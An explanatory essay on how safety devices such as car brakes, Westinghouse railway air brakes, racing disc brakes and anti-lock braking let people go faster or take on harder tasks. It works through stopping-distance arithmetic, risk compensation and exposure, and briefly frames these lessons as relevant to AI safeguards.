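# Safety devices that let people go faster or take on harder tasks, and what they suggest about AI safety

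## How a safety device can raise performance

A safety device makes accidents less likely or less harmful. Some also change what people attempt. A ship's captain with radar may keep up speed in fog, and a mine owner with lamps that do not ignite gas may open seams he used to avoid. An enabling safety device lowers the danger of an activity enough to make a faster, larger or harder version of it acceptable. Psychologists, engineers and economists have argued since at least the 1930s about how much of a device's safety benefit remains once people adjust their behavior. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where better safeguards may lead developers to use more capable systems for riskier tasks.

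The usual example is the brakes on a car. They exist to slow it down, but hardly anyone would drive at motorway speed without them. Joseph Schumpeter used this point in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to defend patents and price agreements against economists who saw them only as restraints on trade. He wrote that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He made the analogy in passing and did not ask how much faster the cars go or what happens to safety, but school physics is enough for a rough answer.

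### The arithmetic of stopping

A car covers ground in two stages before it stops. While the driver reacts, for a time t, the car carries on at its speed v and covers a distance vt. Then the brakes slow it at a rate a, over a further distance v²/(2a). The whole stopping distance is

D = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose a driver can see 100 m of clear road, takes 1.5 seconds to react and has brakes that slow the car by 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²). The car can stop in time from a speed of up to about 82 km/h. This speed is the driver's operating limit. An operating limit is the speed, load, weather or power level beyond which an operator may not or will not go. Brakes twice as strong, at 8 m/s², raise the limit to about 107 km/h. These stronger brakes are only a little better than ordinary ones. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives 98 m as the stopping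 distance for an average family car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road.

Doubling the strength of the brakes lets a car go only 30% faster and still stop within 100 m. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and stronger brakes don't shorten the distance the car travels before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. At 107 km/h, that distance is 45 of the 100 m.

With strong brakes, the driver can keep to the old 82 km/h, stop in 67 m and have 33 m to spare, or drive at 107 km/h and have nothing to spare, as with the old brakes. In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, the psychologists Gibson and Crooks (1938) expected something close to the faster choice. They wrote that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and allows only the same relative margin as before.

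Driving faster is still more dangerous, even with the same margin. At 107 km/h the car carries about 69% more energy than at 82 km/h, and all of it goes into the crash if the driver never sees the obstacle. If wear or overheating makes the strong brakes perform like the old ones, the car hits the obstacle at about 76 km/h, whereas a driver who had stayed at 82 km/h would still just stop. The impact is so fast because a braking car loses less speed in the early metres of braking than in the later ones. The old brakes need about 111 m to stop a car from 107 km/h, and the obstacle stands halfway through that distance, where the car still has about 71% of its speed. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* gives a similar example, in which a car that brakes at the same point from 67 km/h instead of 60 km/h hits at 30 km/h.

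A driver who relies on strong brakes can be in danger even when they work. The same Queensland page takes the friction of a wet road as 0.7, against 1 for a dry one, and at 0.7 the tyres can slow a car by no more than about 6.9 m/s², however good the brakes. The weak brakes never reach that limit, so rain makes no difference to the driver at 82 km/h. In the wet, the driver at 107 km/h hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h. That driver is in a state of dependence, meaning that the activity has grown to a level that is dangerous if the safety device fails or the conditions it relies on are missing.

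### Why fewer accidents per trip can mean more deaths

The number of deaths depends on more than one driver's safety margin. Total harm is the accident rate (accidents per unit of activity, such as per trip or per flight hour) multiplied by the exposure (how much of the activity takes place) and the harm per accident. *Traffic safety*, a 2025 European guideline on automated vehicles from Connected Automated Driving, similarly treats exposure, risk and consequence as the factors that determine deaths and injuries. A safety device can lower one of these factors while raising another.

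Suppose a new device halves the accident rate on a mountain road, and the safer road attracts three times the traffic.

| | Before | After | After, if people also drive faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a year | 10 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Accidents per million trips | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths per accident | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Deaths a year | 20 | 30 | 45 |

Every traveller is safer than before, even in the last column, where the risk of death on a single trip falls from 2 in a million to 1.5 in a million, but more people die in total.

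On real roads, risk per mile has sometimes fallen while total deaths rose, though never because of one device alone. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), whose early figures are no doubt rough, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 36 in 1900 to about 23 in 1904. Over the same period, the distance Americans drove each year grew to seven and a half times what it had been, and annual deaths rose from 36 to 172. In a milder case, fatal crashes per 100 million miles fell by about 4% between 1975 and 1976 while deaths rose by almost a thousand, according to the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Trends Table 6*.

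### How much of the gain people keep

Risk compensation means that people take more risk because something has made the activity safer. In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund described this as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. It can be a reasonable choice. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, treats it as an ordinary trade-off in which people go faster because extra speed now adds less danger. Economists have a formal model of that choice.

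Writers use "risk compensation" in two senses, which has muddied the debate. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) point out that some mean any riskier response, while others mean that people go all the way back to a level of risk they are comfortable with. The stronger claim is also called risk homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes compensation, which researchers can observe in behaviour, from homeostasis, a supposed mechanism in the mind. The looser sense is more useful here because it leaves open how much of the added safety is offset by riskier behaviour.

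The traffic researcher Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), wrote the size down as a single number. Engineers first estimate how much safer a change would make things if nobody altered their behaviour. Then

actual gain = (1 + f) × expected gain,

where f measures the response. If f is 0, people keep the whole gain. Between 0 and −1 they offset part of it, at −1 they offset all of it, and below −1 they end up worse off than before. A positive f means that people grew more careful, so that the gain is larger than the engineers expected.

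The braking example can produce all of these except the last. The *Transport System and Transport Policy* (2023) reports a 2019 meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues in which deaths rise roughly with speed to the power 5.5, other things being equal, so driving 1% faster means about 5.6% more deaths. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the strong brakes would halve deaths per kilometre if drivers stayed at 82 km/h.

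| New speed | Deaths per km (old brakes at 82 km/h = 100) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 82 km/h | 50 | gain kept |
| 88 km/h | about 74 | partly offset |
| 93 km/h | about 100 | fully offset |
| 107 km/h | more than 200 | more than offset |

These figures are rough because they assume that the effects of brakes and speed multiply, which may not be true. In the last row, Gibson and Crooks's driver, who keeps exactly the old stopping margin, would be more than twice as likely to die as before. To keep that driver's risk of death the same, the new brakes would have to prevent about three in four deaths at the old speed.

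Evans found real cases of every kind. He estimated f for compulsory seat belts at between −0.1 and 0.2, meaning that drivers kept roughly the whole safety gain. An experiment he ran with Herman in 1976 gave an intermediate result. Drivers waited in a stationary car and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, sometimes with full acceleration and sometimes with less. The better acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds of margin, but drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Evans placed painted pedestrian crossings among the worst cases. A 1972 study by Herms found that, relative to the number of people crossing, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at marked crossings as at unmarked ones.

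So full offset is possible but not inevitable. In a 1949 passage that Evans quotes, Smeed wrote that there will nearly always be some tendency for drivers to go faster on better roads, but no reason why the number of accidents should always stay exactly the same. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 18.65 in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023, which would be hard to explain if drivers cancelled every improvement.

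### Two ways to do more

A safety device can lead people to do more in two ways. The same operator may do the same job faster or with less care, like the driver who speeds up from 82 to 107 km/h. People may also start doing something that nobody would have attempted before. A pilot without instruments should not fly in cloud, where the ground is not visible. Instruments make flights in cloud possible, and some of those flights end in accidents.

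Risk compensation and new activity call for different evidence. To find out whether the same operators take more risk, a researcher should watch the same people do the same task with and without the device, as Evans and Herman did, and see whether speeds rise or margins shrink. To detect new activity, a researcher should look at the work done beyond the old operating limit and who does it. If familiar trips become as safe as the engineers predicted, and all the extra deaths occur on trips that were impossible before, then exposure has grown and the familiar trips show no sign of risk compensation. Neither overall totals nor an average accident rate that combines easy old trips with hard new ones can show this.

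The most common mistake in judging a safety device is to ignore exposure, or how much people use it. In Herms's study, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. That nearly sixfold difference overstates the danger of marked crossings because many more people used them. The people who adopt a device may also differ from those who do not. Evans cites a study in which holders of an American sports-car racing licence crashed more on ordinary roads than comparable drivers. Perhaps skill made them bolder, or perhaps bold drivers sought the licence and would have crashed even more without the training.

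If speeds rise before brakes improve, better brakes may be a response to fast driving as much as a cause of it. A 1929 New Zealand newspaper article, *Modern Braking*, complained that brakes had lagged far behind speed for years. The history of disc and anti-lock brakes includes some of both, with brakes following higher speeds and also enabling them. Drivers may also take time to respond to a safety device. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) describes four-week trials in which drivers using partial automation became distracted, or took their hands off the wheel, more often as the weeks went by, a change that a test on the first day would have missed.

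An anecdote about a cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet doesn't establish much. Mantzari and colleagues argue that the test is the average result across a population, and the systematic reviews they collected on helmets, HIV prevention and HPV vaccination found no good evidence of riskier behaviour. Mantzari and colleagues regard the evidence on driving as still contested, mostly because the studies are observational.

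### When more deaths are not a mistake

A rise in total deaths does not by itself make a safety device a mistake, because people value the activity it makes safer. On the invented mountain road, ten more people die each year, but travellers make 20 million more trips, perhaps to visit relatives or go to hospital. The people making these extra trips stayed at home when the risk of death was 2 in a million and chose to go when it was 1 in a million, so the trip is presumably worth at least that much danger to them. Banning the device would save ten lives a year on balance, but it would also stop those trips and double the risk for everyone who was already travelling.

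The argument assumes that travellers know roughly how large the risk is, but a driver who has never felt the brakes fade may not. It also assumes that they bear the risk themselves, but a faster car can hit a pedestrian, who gets none of the time the driver saved. Such external harm, meaning harm to people other than the one who chooses how much risk to take, has to be counted separately from the driver's own trade-off between time and risk.

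## Railway air brakes and longer, heavier trains

For the first forty years of railways, a train's driver could do little to stop it. American drivers, called engineers, could reverse the engine or brake the locomotive and the fuel wagon behind it, but brakemen worked the brakes on the cars. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* describes them turning a handwheel at the end of a car. On freight trains they did this from the roofs while the train was moving. In an emergency the engineer whistled for "down brakes" and waited, while a train at 40 miles an hour (64 km/h) travelled 59 feet every second.

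Invention & Technology's *“St. George” Westinghouse* tells how the engineer of the Pacific Express saw a wrecked freight train lying across a drawbridge at Wappinger Creek, New York, and whistled for the brakes. The express had hardly begun to slow when it hit tank cars full of oil, and thirty people died.

### A brake that comes on when it breaks

George Westinghouse ran his first air-braked train out of Pittsburgh in September 1868 and patented the design the next year. A steam pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank. To stop the train, the engineer let air from the tank into a pipe running under the cars, and the air drove a piston on each car that pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. Trains with hand brakes seldom stopped from 30 miles an hour in less than 1,600 feet (about 490 m), while trains with the air brake took about 500 feet on average.

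Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a train with the new brake could in theory run at about 54 miles an hour and still stop in the old distance. The real gain was smaller because brake shoes gripped less well the faster the wheels turned, as shown in 1878 trials that Morse (1893) reports in *Railway Brakes*.

The first design had a serious flaw. If a hose burst or a coupling parted, the air escaped and the cars behind the break had no power brakes. This was especially dangerous when a train came apart on a hill.

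Westinghouse's automatic brake, which he began to patent in 1872, reversed the earlier system. The pipe stays full of compressed air while the train runs, and a fall in pressure applies the brakes. Each car has its own small tank of air and a "triple valve", named for its three jobs. While pressure in the pipe is high, the valve fills the tank and keeps the brakes released. When the engineer lets some air out of the pipe, the higher pressure in the tank moves the valve, and air flows from the tank into the brake cylinder, applying the brakes. Restoring the pressure releases the brakes and refills the tank. If the train splits, the pipe empties and the brakes come on automatically (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

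The automatic brake could still fail. Each car had hand-operated cocks for closing the brake pipe during coupling, and if someone left one shut, the engineer could not brake the cars behind it. Morse puts the number of cocks on a fifty-wagon train at 150. The Westinghouse company's own representatives blamed a shut cock for a fatal accident at Peat's Ferry in New South Wales, and Morse was once on a train that overshot its platform by half a mile for the same reason. This is an example of dependence, since the train was running at a speed that only working brakes made safe.

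### The delay at the back of the train

With air brakes, weight alone was no longer much of an obstacle, because every extra car brought its own brakes, whereas a railway with hand brakes had to add men. But air left the pipe only at the locomotive, so the fall in pressure took many seconds to reach the last car. The front cars slowed first, and the rear ones ran into them. This was tolerable in passenger trains of about ten cars, but not in freight trains of fifty.

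The Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railway officers that set standards for rolling stock, held trials in 1886 and 1887 to find a brake fit for long freight trains. The trials were on the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad at Burlington, Iowa. Five makers competed in the first year. Three entered "buffer" brakes, which work when the cars push against each other, one entered a vacuum brake, and Westinghouse entered the automatic air brake. The association's committee tested stops with trains of up to fifty cars, pulled trains apart on purpose, and had engineers hold a half-loaded train to 15 miles an hour down two miles of hill.

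The buffer brakes jolted the cars so violently that they were soon ruled out. Westinghouse's brake did well in ordinary stops, but it too produced heavy shocks in emergency stops, and the committee declined to recommend any of the entries. Westinghouse then redesigned the triple valve so that each car let some air out of the brake pipe, which passed the signal on faster.

| Westinghouse brake | Delay before the 50th car braked fully | Emergency stops |
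|---|---|---|
| 1886 trials | about 20 seconds | violent shocks |
| May 1887 trials | about 6 seconds | shorter, with worse shocks |
| Autumn 1887, after the trials | about 2.5 seconds | no noticeable shock |

The middle result occurred because each brake now gripped so much harder that even a six-second lag did more damage. Observers in the rear car were thrown along its length, and at least one person broke a leg. Brakes with electrically controlled valves stopped the train smoothly because the signal reached every car at once, and the committee concluded that air brakes worked by electricity were best. It had good reason to doubt their reliability, because a broken wire had made one of them, the Carpenter brake, fail completely on its last stop.

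Within months Westinghouse had solved the problem with air alone. According to Usselman, a wider pipe and another change to the valve let a pressure wave travel the length of the train almost at once. Westinghouse then demonstrated the brake on a fifty-car train in about a dozen cities. When empty, the train stopped from 20 miles an hour within 200 feet, and in 1888 the association made that distance part of its standard.

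### Why freight lines waited

By about 1877 almost every American passenger train had air brakes. According to Usselman's figures, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had the automatic version in 1889, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

The shocks explain part of the gap. Usselman stresses another cause, which is that railways passed their roughly one million freight cars from one company to the next. Passenger cars mostly stayed on their owners' trains. A company that fitted brakes to its own freight cars would still be hauling everyone else's, and a single car without an air pipe cuts off the air to all the cars behind it. The benefit therefore came only when nearly everyone had bought the same equipment, and the railways first had to build an organisation that could agree on a standard.

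The exceptions were western lines with steep grades and little exchange of cars, which fitted freight brakes early. Stopping was the hard part of the job on hills, so these railways paid for the brakes without being required to. According to notes published by Stanford University, 75 to 80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

Elsewhere, the people in danger mostly had no say in choosing the equipment. A brakeman's fall from a car roof cost his employer little, so the harm was external in the sense used above, though he had at least taken the job. Brakemen's organisations and reformers campaigned for a law, which railway companies opposed. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required trains in interstate commerce to have power brakes that could control their speed without brakemen, and couplers that joined without a worker standing between the cars. Congress set a deadline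 of 1898 but extended it to 1900 after many companies pleaded that the depression of the 1890s had left them short of money. Both devices were standard equipment by the early 1900s.

Linda Hall Library credits these changes with a "dramatic reduction" in deaths and injuries among brakemen, but gives no figures. A reduction is plausible, since men no longer had to run along roofs or stand between moving cars. It is harder to tell how much of it was due to the brake, because the couplers arrived at the same time. The effect on overall safety looks less favourable. In 1910 railways lost about $50 million to accidents, a larger share of operating costs than in 1880 or 1890. However, busier lines and larger compensation payments could have raised these losses even while deaths per train-mile fell.

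### How much of the growth was due to the brake

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers says that the air brake led to "longer and faster locomotives". This is partly true of passenger trains. By the late 1880s some of them ran at 50 to 60 miles an hour, which would have been reckless with hand brakes. The air brake made high speeds usable on ordinary journeys, but it did not make them possible, since locomotives could already reach about 40 miles an hour in 1830.

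*Time of Stopping a Train*, a newspaper item, compares the ordinary passenger brake, which worked at 70 pounds of air pressure, with a later one that worked at 110. The ordinary brake stopped a train from 65 miles an hour in 1,635 feet, and the later one stopped a train from 70 miles an hour in 1,630 feet. An engineer with the later brake could therefore go 5 miles an hour faster without needing more distance to stop.

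Freight trains got heavier rather than faster. They averaged roughly 12 to 18 miles an hour in Pennsylvania in 1888, and the national average in 1920 was about 10. The average locomotive weighed 35 tons in the 1870s and 72 tons in 1909, and freight cars in 1910 could carry more than three times as much as in 1870. Trains had started to get heavier well before most freight cars had air brakes.

Usselman accepts that, with hindsight, the brake may have raised productivity much less than steel rails did. Rough estimates of the extra cost of moving 1910 traffic with 1870 technology also suggest this.

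| Improvement since 1870 | Estimated saving in 1910 |
|---|---|
| Steel rails in place of iron | $479 million |
| Stronger locomotives, beyond what steel rails explain | $420 million |
| Larger freight cars | $329 million |
| Air brakes and automatic couplers together | $77 million |

By these estimates, brakes and couplers account for about 6% of the total. Steel rails account for a much larger share because they lasted more than ten times as long as iron rails and could carry engines that would have crushed iron. The estimate for brakes and couplers assumes that trains would have run a third slower without them, and counts the cost of the extra wages and rolling stock, minus the fuel saved.

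The 6% estimate may understate the brake's importance for two reasons. It stops in 1910, before the longest trains, and it treats each improvement's effect as separate, although a heavy train on a mountain needs both rails that can carry it and brakes that can hold it. The estimate also leaves out signals. Railways had begun to use block signals, which keep trains a safe distance apart, in the 1860s, and some of the safety that people credit to brakes probably came from these signals.

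### One train of 150 cars or two of 75

By the 1930s freight trains had outgrown the 1887 brake valve. Time reported in 1934 that a delay of as little as nine seconds between the first and last brakes could make a long train buckle and throw cars off the track. Even without a derailment, the cars wore each other out by crashing together. Railways kept lengthening their trains anyway, because running one train of 150 cars was much cheaper than running two of 75.

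By 1934, a faster valve, the AB, had been on sale for three years, and the railways' association already required it on new cars. That year, 80% of the members voted to fit it to existing cars as well, within ten years. About two million cars still had older brakes and a set cost $145, so the total cost was about $290 million, at a time when most railways had no cash to spare.

Unlike in 1893, nobody had to force this brake on the industry. The vote did bind the minority, because a long train got the full benefit only if every car had the new valve. Longer trains came first, and the delay became dangerous. The better valve then made those trains acceptable and left room for even longer ones.

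### Trains more than two miles long

American freight trains have since grown longer again. Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says* (2024) reports that average length rose about 25% between 2008 and 2017, and by 2021 some trains were nearly 14,000 feet (4.3 km) long. Longer trains save railways money on crews and locomotives.

A pressure signal in the brake pipe cannot travel faster than sound, about 1,100 feet a second, so if only the leading locomotive lets air out, the last car of a 12,000-foot train cannot begin to brake for more than ten seconds. Railways reduce this delay by placing remotely controlled locomotives along the train, which can work the brakes from several points, and by fitting a radio-controlled device to the last car. The extra locomotives also spread the pulling force, and the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a study ordered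 by the US Congress, says that they helped make coal and ore trains of 120 cars or more common from the 1960s. These locomotives are therefore a safety device that allows longer, heavier trains, but a train that depends on them can be in trouble if the radio link drops.

The main concern in the study is the "manifest" train, which mixes loaded and empty cars of many types. Cars of different weights pull and push on each other unevenly as the train speeds up, brakes or crosses a hill, and these forces can break a coupler or lift a wheel off the rail in a curve. Between 1996 and 2018, manifest trains derailed 40% more often per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile) than loaded trains of identical cars. Their rate of derailments due to human error was more than four times as high.

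Railways argue that longer trains reduce exposure, because fewer trains mean fewer chances to derail. That is a fair point, but on the four largest US railways, derailments blamed on how crews assembled or handled the train rose markedly from 2019, as trains were getting longer. This was the committee's most worrying finding. The committee measured these derailments per ton-mile, which already accounts for moving the same freight in fewer trains.

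This is only a correlation. The railways were also cutting staff and changing their schedules in those years, and a rise in one class of derailment does not show that derailments of all kinds increased. The railways' trade association said the study "has several shortcomings" (Vantuono, *TRB Releases Long-Train 'Consensus Study'*). Train length affects severity and exposure in opposite directions. A longer train tends to put more cars off the track when it derails, which makes a chemical spill more likely, and people living beside the line bear much of that harm.

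Peter Swan, a member of the committee, told the Associated Press that long trains are not inherently dangerous but become so without proper planning of how to put them together (*Railroads and regulators must address the dangers of long trains*, 2024). The evidence seems to support his view.

Later tests by the Federal Railroad Administration, the US safety regulator, found that air brakes on long trains worked largely as expected in controlled conditions. But *FRA Finalizes New Research Reports* says that longer trains with locomotives only at the front responded slightly more slowly and were more likely to release their brakes unintentionally. Adding locomotives along the train improved braking, but forces between cars were still high in some sections on climbs.

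Unintended brake release is an old problem. In the nineteenth century, the Pennsylvania Railroad tried a fifty-car train on the eastern slope of the Alleghenies. The engineer, who was used to ten cars, applied the brakes and closed his valve quickly, so air surged forward from the rear of the pipe and released the brakes on the leading cars. This happened three or four times, with less air left each time, until Westinghouse, who was riding in the cab, took over and eased the train down. He later helped design a valve that let the air out more evenly.

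## Car brakes, from racing to anti-lock systems

The braking delay in long freight trains hardly matters in a car, which is short enough for all its brakes to come on together. The problem at high speed is heat, because brakes turn a car's energy of motion into heat. A racing car slowing from 240 km/h to 60 km/h loses fifteen times as much energy as it would in stopping from 60 km/h.

In the early 1950s nearly all cars had drum brakes, in which curved shoes press outwards against the inside of a drum that turns with the wheel. The drum traps the heat. As the shoe linings get hotter they grip less, and the drum expands away from them, so the driver has to press the pedal harder for less effect. Drivers call this fade. A disc brake squeezes pads against both sides of an open disc, where air can carry the heat away. It also avoids self-servo action, in which a turning drum drags the shoes harder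 against itself. According to Motor Sport's *Disc Brakes*, self-servo action could make a car unstable under braking and made the braking force harder to control.

### Disc brakes at Le Mans

Chrysler offered disc brakes on one of its models from 1950 but soon dropped them. Motor Sport's *Inside view* credits Jaguar and the tyre company Dunlop with the first workable disc-brake system for road and racing cars. Stirling Moss first raced it at Goodwood, in England, in April 1952. He drove cautiously to spare the brakes and still set the fastest lap.

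In June 1953 Tony Rolt and Duncan Hamilton won the 24-hour race at Le Mans, in France, in a disc-braked Jaguar C-type, averaging 105.85 mph (170 km/h). Motor Sport's *1953 Le Mans 24 hours* (1953) reported that this was the first time anyone had averaged more than 100 mph for the full race. Other C-types came second and fourth. At the end of the long Mulsanne straight, the C-types could stop in about half the distance that rival cars needed, and they did much of their overtaking while slowing for the corner there.

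Stronger brakes raise a car's average speed because the driver can stay at full speed for longer. Suppose a car arrives at 240 km/h and has to take the corner at 60 km/h. With brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², the driver must start braking 521 m before the corner, and that stretch takes 12.5 seconds. With brakes twice as strong, the driver holds 240 km/h for another 260 m and covers the same stretch in about 10.2 seconds. The 2.3 seconds saved are less than 1% of a lap that took nearly five minutes, but saving them on every lap gains about 34 km over 24 hours, and stronger brakes save time at the other corners too.

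The race's organisers credit the brakes with much more. 24 Hours of Le Mans' *Jaguar “brakes” with the drum tradition to usher in the disc era* attributes the 1953 car's performance largely to disc brakes, noting that it went 477 km further than the winning Jaguar of 1951 with only about 20 more horsepower. That seems too generous, because cars without disc brakes had become much faster too. The American Cunningham C-5R, which did not have them, finished third at an average of 104.14 mph, according to the Revs Institute, a car museum. It was nearly 8 mph faster than the 1952 winner and finished only about 66 km behind the Jaguar after 24 hours. That gap probably understates the brakes' benefit, because the Cunningham was the fastest car over the timed kilometre and the Jaguar had to make up that time elsewhere.

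Motor Sport's *1953 Jaguar wins Le Mans at a record speed* lists winning distances that rose by 123 km in 1952 and by 354 km in 1953, to 4,088 km, then stayed close to that for the next two years. Jaguar won again in 1955, 1956 and 1957, and its rivals gradually adopted disc brakes, according to 24 Hours of Le Mans' *24 Hours Centenary*.

Racing drivers use better brakes to go faster because races reward only speed. Ordinary drivers also like to arrive sooner, but they have no prize to win and may prefer to keep some of the improvement as added safety. Anti-lock brakes gave researchers a chance to measure how much of the improvement ordinary drivers keep.

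### What anti-lock brakes do

In an emergency, many drivers press the brake pedal so hard that the wheels stop turning and the car slides. Steering has no effect if the front wheels lock, and the car can spin if the rear wheels do. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) monitors each wheel. When one is about to lock, the system briefly releases and reapplies that wheel's brake, many times a second, so the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal.

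The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, tested ABS on a track between 1988 and 1991. Kahane and Dang (2009) summarise the results in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. With ABS on, no car swung sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel. With ABS off, cars swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on one slippery wet surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels push up a ridge of gravel that helps stop the car.

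These tests, which used expert drivers who knew what was coming, suggested that ABS should prevent many crashes on wet roads, especially those in which a driver loses control and leaves the road. A German analysis of crashes in cars without ABS predicted that fitting it to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

### The Munich taxis

In the early 1980s, before ABS was widespread, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested it on taxi drivers in Munich to check the theory of risk homeostasis. If the theory was right, ABS would not improve safety in the long run, because it does not change how much risk drivers will accept.

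*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a study that assigned drivers at random to taxis with and without ABS. Random assignment matters because careful people may be more likely to choose safety equipment. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The two groups had about the same number of crashes, but the types of crashes differed. The study lists six ways drivers might be compensating, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

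This is some of the better evidence for full offset, though it has limits. The crash records and the observations of behaviour come from different years, so the observations cannot show directly what caused the crashes. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they drive all day, get to know their cars well and earn more if they finish a trip sooner. Somewhat like racing drivers, they have more reason than most people to use better brakes to save time.

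### Fewer crashes, but no fewer deaths

American crash records cover far more drivers, but those drivers were not assigned their cars at random. To account for this, NHTSA's researchers compared cars of the same models with and without ABS, and compared crash types that ABS might affect with types that it should not.

An early NHTSA analysis compared fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 involving the last cars built without ABS and the first cars built with it. The cars without ABS ran off the road in 431 crashes and were in 1,021 crashes with other vehicles on dry roads, where ABS makes little difference. For the cars with ABS, the numbers were 463 and 858. The ratio of run-off-road crashes to dry-road crashes with other vehicles rose from 0.42 to 0.54, so the cars with ABS had about 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes than expected. By the same method, they had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other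 vehicles on wet roads.

Track tests had shown no sign that more cars would leave the road. Congress had told NHTSA in 1991 to consider requiring anti-lock brakes, but in 1996 the agency postponed any requirement indefinitely. Meanwhile, it joined carmakers and insurers in a campaign to teach drivers to keep their foot on the brake pedal instead of pumping it.

Kahane and Dang then studied crashes from 1995 to 2007, after the campaign had begun. Their comparison group was mainly cars that were stationary, moving slowly, hit from behind, or not at fault in a crash on a dry road. The results for passenger cars were as follows.

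| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer (not significant) | 6% fewer |
| Running off the road | 9% more | 1% more (not significant) |
| At-fault crashes with other vehicles | 4% fewer (not significant) | 17% fewer |

Cars with ABS also had 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. On wet, snowy or icy roads, at-fault crashes with other vehicles fell by 37%, while fatal crashes in which the car left the road rose by 34%. Results for light trucks and vans were broadly similar, with no clear change in fatal crashes and 8% fewer crashes overall.

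So ABS prevented many ordinary crashes without reducing deaths overall. It may still be worth its price. Kahane and Dang estimated that the damage and minor injuries it prevented would have cost $6.0 to $7.6 billion a year, while fitting it to every new vehicle would cost about $6.5 billion.

The comparison group may make ABS look a little more effective than it is. A car that stops quickly on a wet road could be more likely to get hit from behind, and such crashes count as ones that ABS does not affect. If they became more common, other types of crashes would look less common by comparison.

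### Whether ABS made drivers bolder

Risk compensation is one of several possible explanations for the extra cars leaving the road. If a driver panics and wrenches the wheel, a car with locked front wheels slides straight on, but a car with ABS turns and may go off the road. Drivers might also have lifted their foot when they felt the pedal vibrate. Carmakers may also have made some models sportier in the same year they added ABS.

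Track experiments support the idea that ABS leads people to drive more boldly. Smiley and Rochford had 80 people drive on a closed course, half of them with ABS. Drivers who had heard about its benefits and practised hard braking with it went faster than those with ordinary brakes. But a closed course has no oncoming traffic, and drivers may behave differently where a mistake could kill them.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, therefore measured speeds on real roads. They stood on bridges over four Ohio highways and recorded passing cars from behind with a laser speed gun and a camera, so that drivers would not notice in time to slow down. They used the number plates to identify which cars had ABS. These cars were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant on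 wet or dry roads. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not adapt to ABS in "real world" driving.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Elvik and colleagues' estimate of how deaths rise with speed implies that going half a mile an hour faster at 65 mph would add about 4% to deaths. A speed difference that small is easy to miss among the many other reasons why one car is faster than another. The researchers also measured speed only in daylight on divided highways, but any extra risk-taking might show up mainly on bends or at night.

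Their stronger argument is that many drivers knew too little about ABS to adapt to it. In a national telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had it. In another experiment, researchers suddenly pushed a Styrofoam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers on a dry road, and 69% of them did not brake hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels. Someone who has never felt ABS work has had little chance to learn to rely on it. This may also be why the results from the Munich taxis and the Ohio highways differed, since taxi drivers had far more practice with their brakes.

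Other evidence suggests that drivers misused ABS. Harless and Hoffer found that between 1993 and 1995 drinking drivers had 64% more fatal crashes in cars with ABS than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. They suggested that drinking drivers were at first especially bad at using the new brakes. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research organisation, drivers who knew more about ABS reported fewer accidents, though even the best informed tended to report about as many as drivers without ABS. If confidence in ABS were the main danger, we might expect drivers who knew more about it to report more accidents.

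Better knowledge could explain why the increase in fatal crashes off the road shrank from 28% to 9%. Kahane and Dang say they cannot explain the rest.

### Why stability control did better

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the same wheel sensors and brakes as ABS, but it also compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to slide, the system brakes individual wheels or cuts the engine's power to bring the car back toward the driver's intended path. Mercedes-Benz first sold ESC in 1997.

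According to a 2007 NHTSA evaluation that Kahane and Dang cite, adding ESC to cars that already had ABS cut fatal crashes by 14%, and fatal crashes in which the car left the road by 36%. For light trucks and vans, which roll over more easily, the reductions were 28% and 70%. Because these figures come from real crashes, they already include the effect of any drivers going faster because they had ESC.

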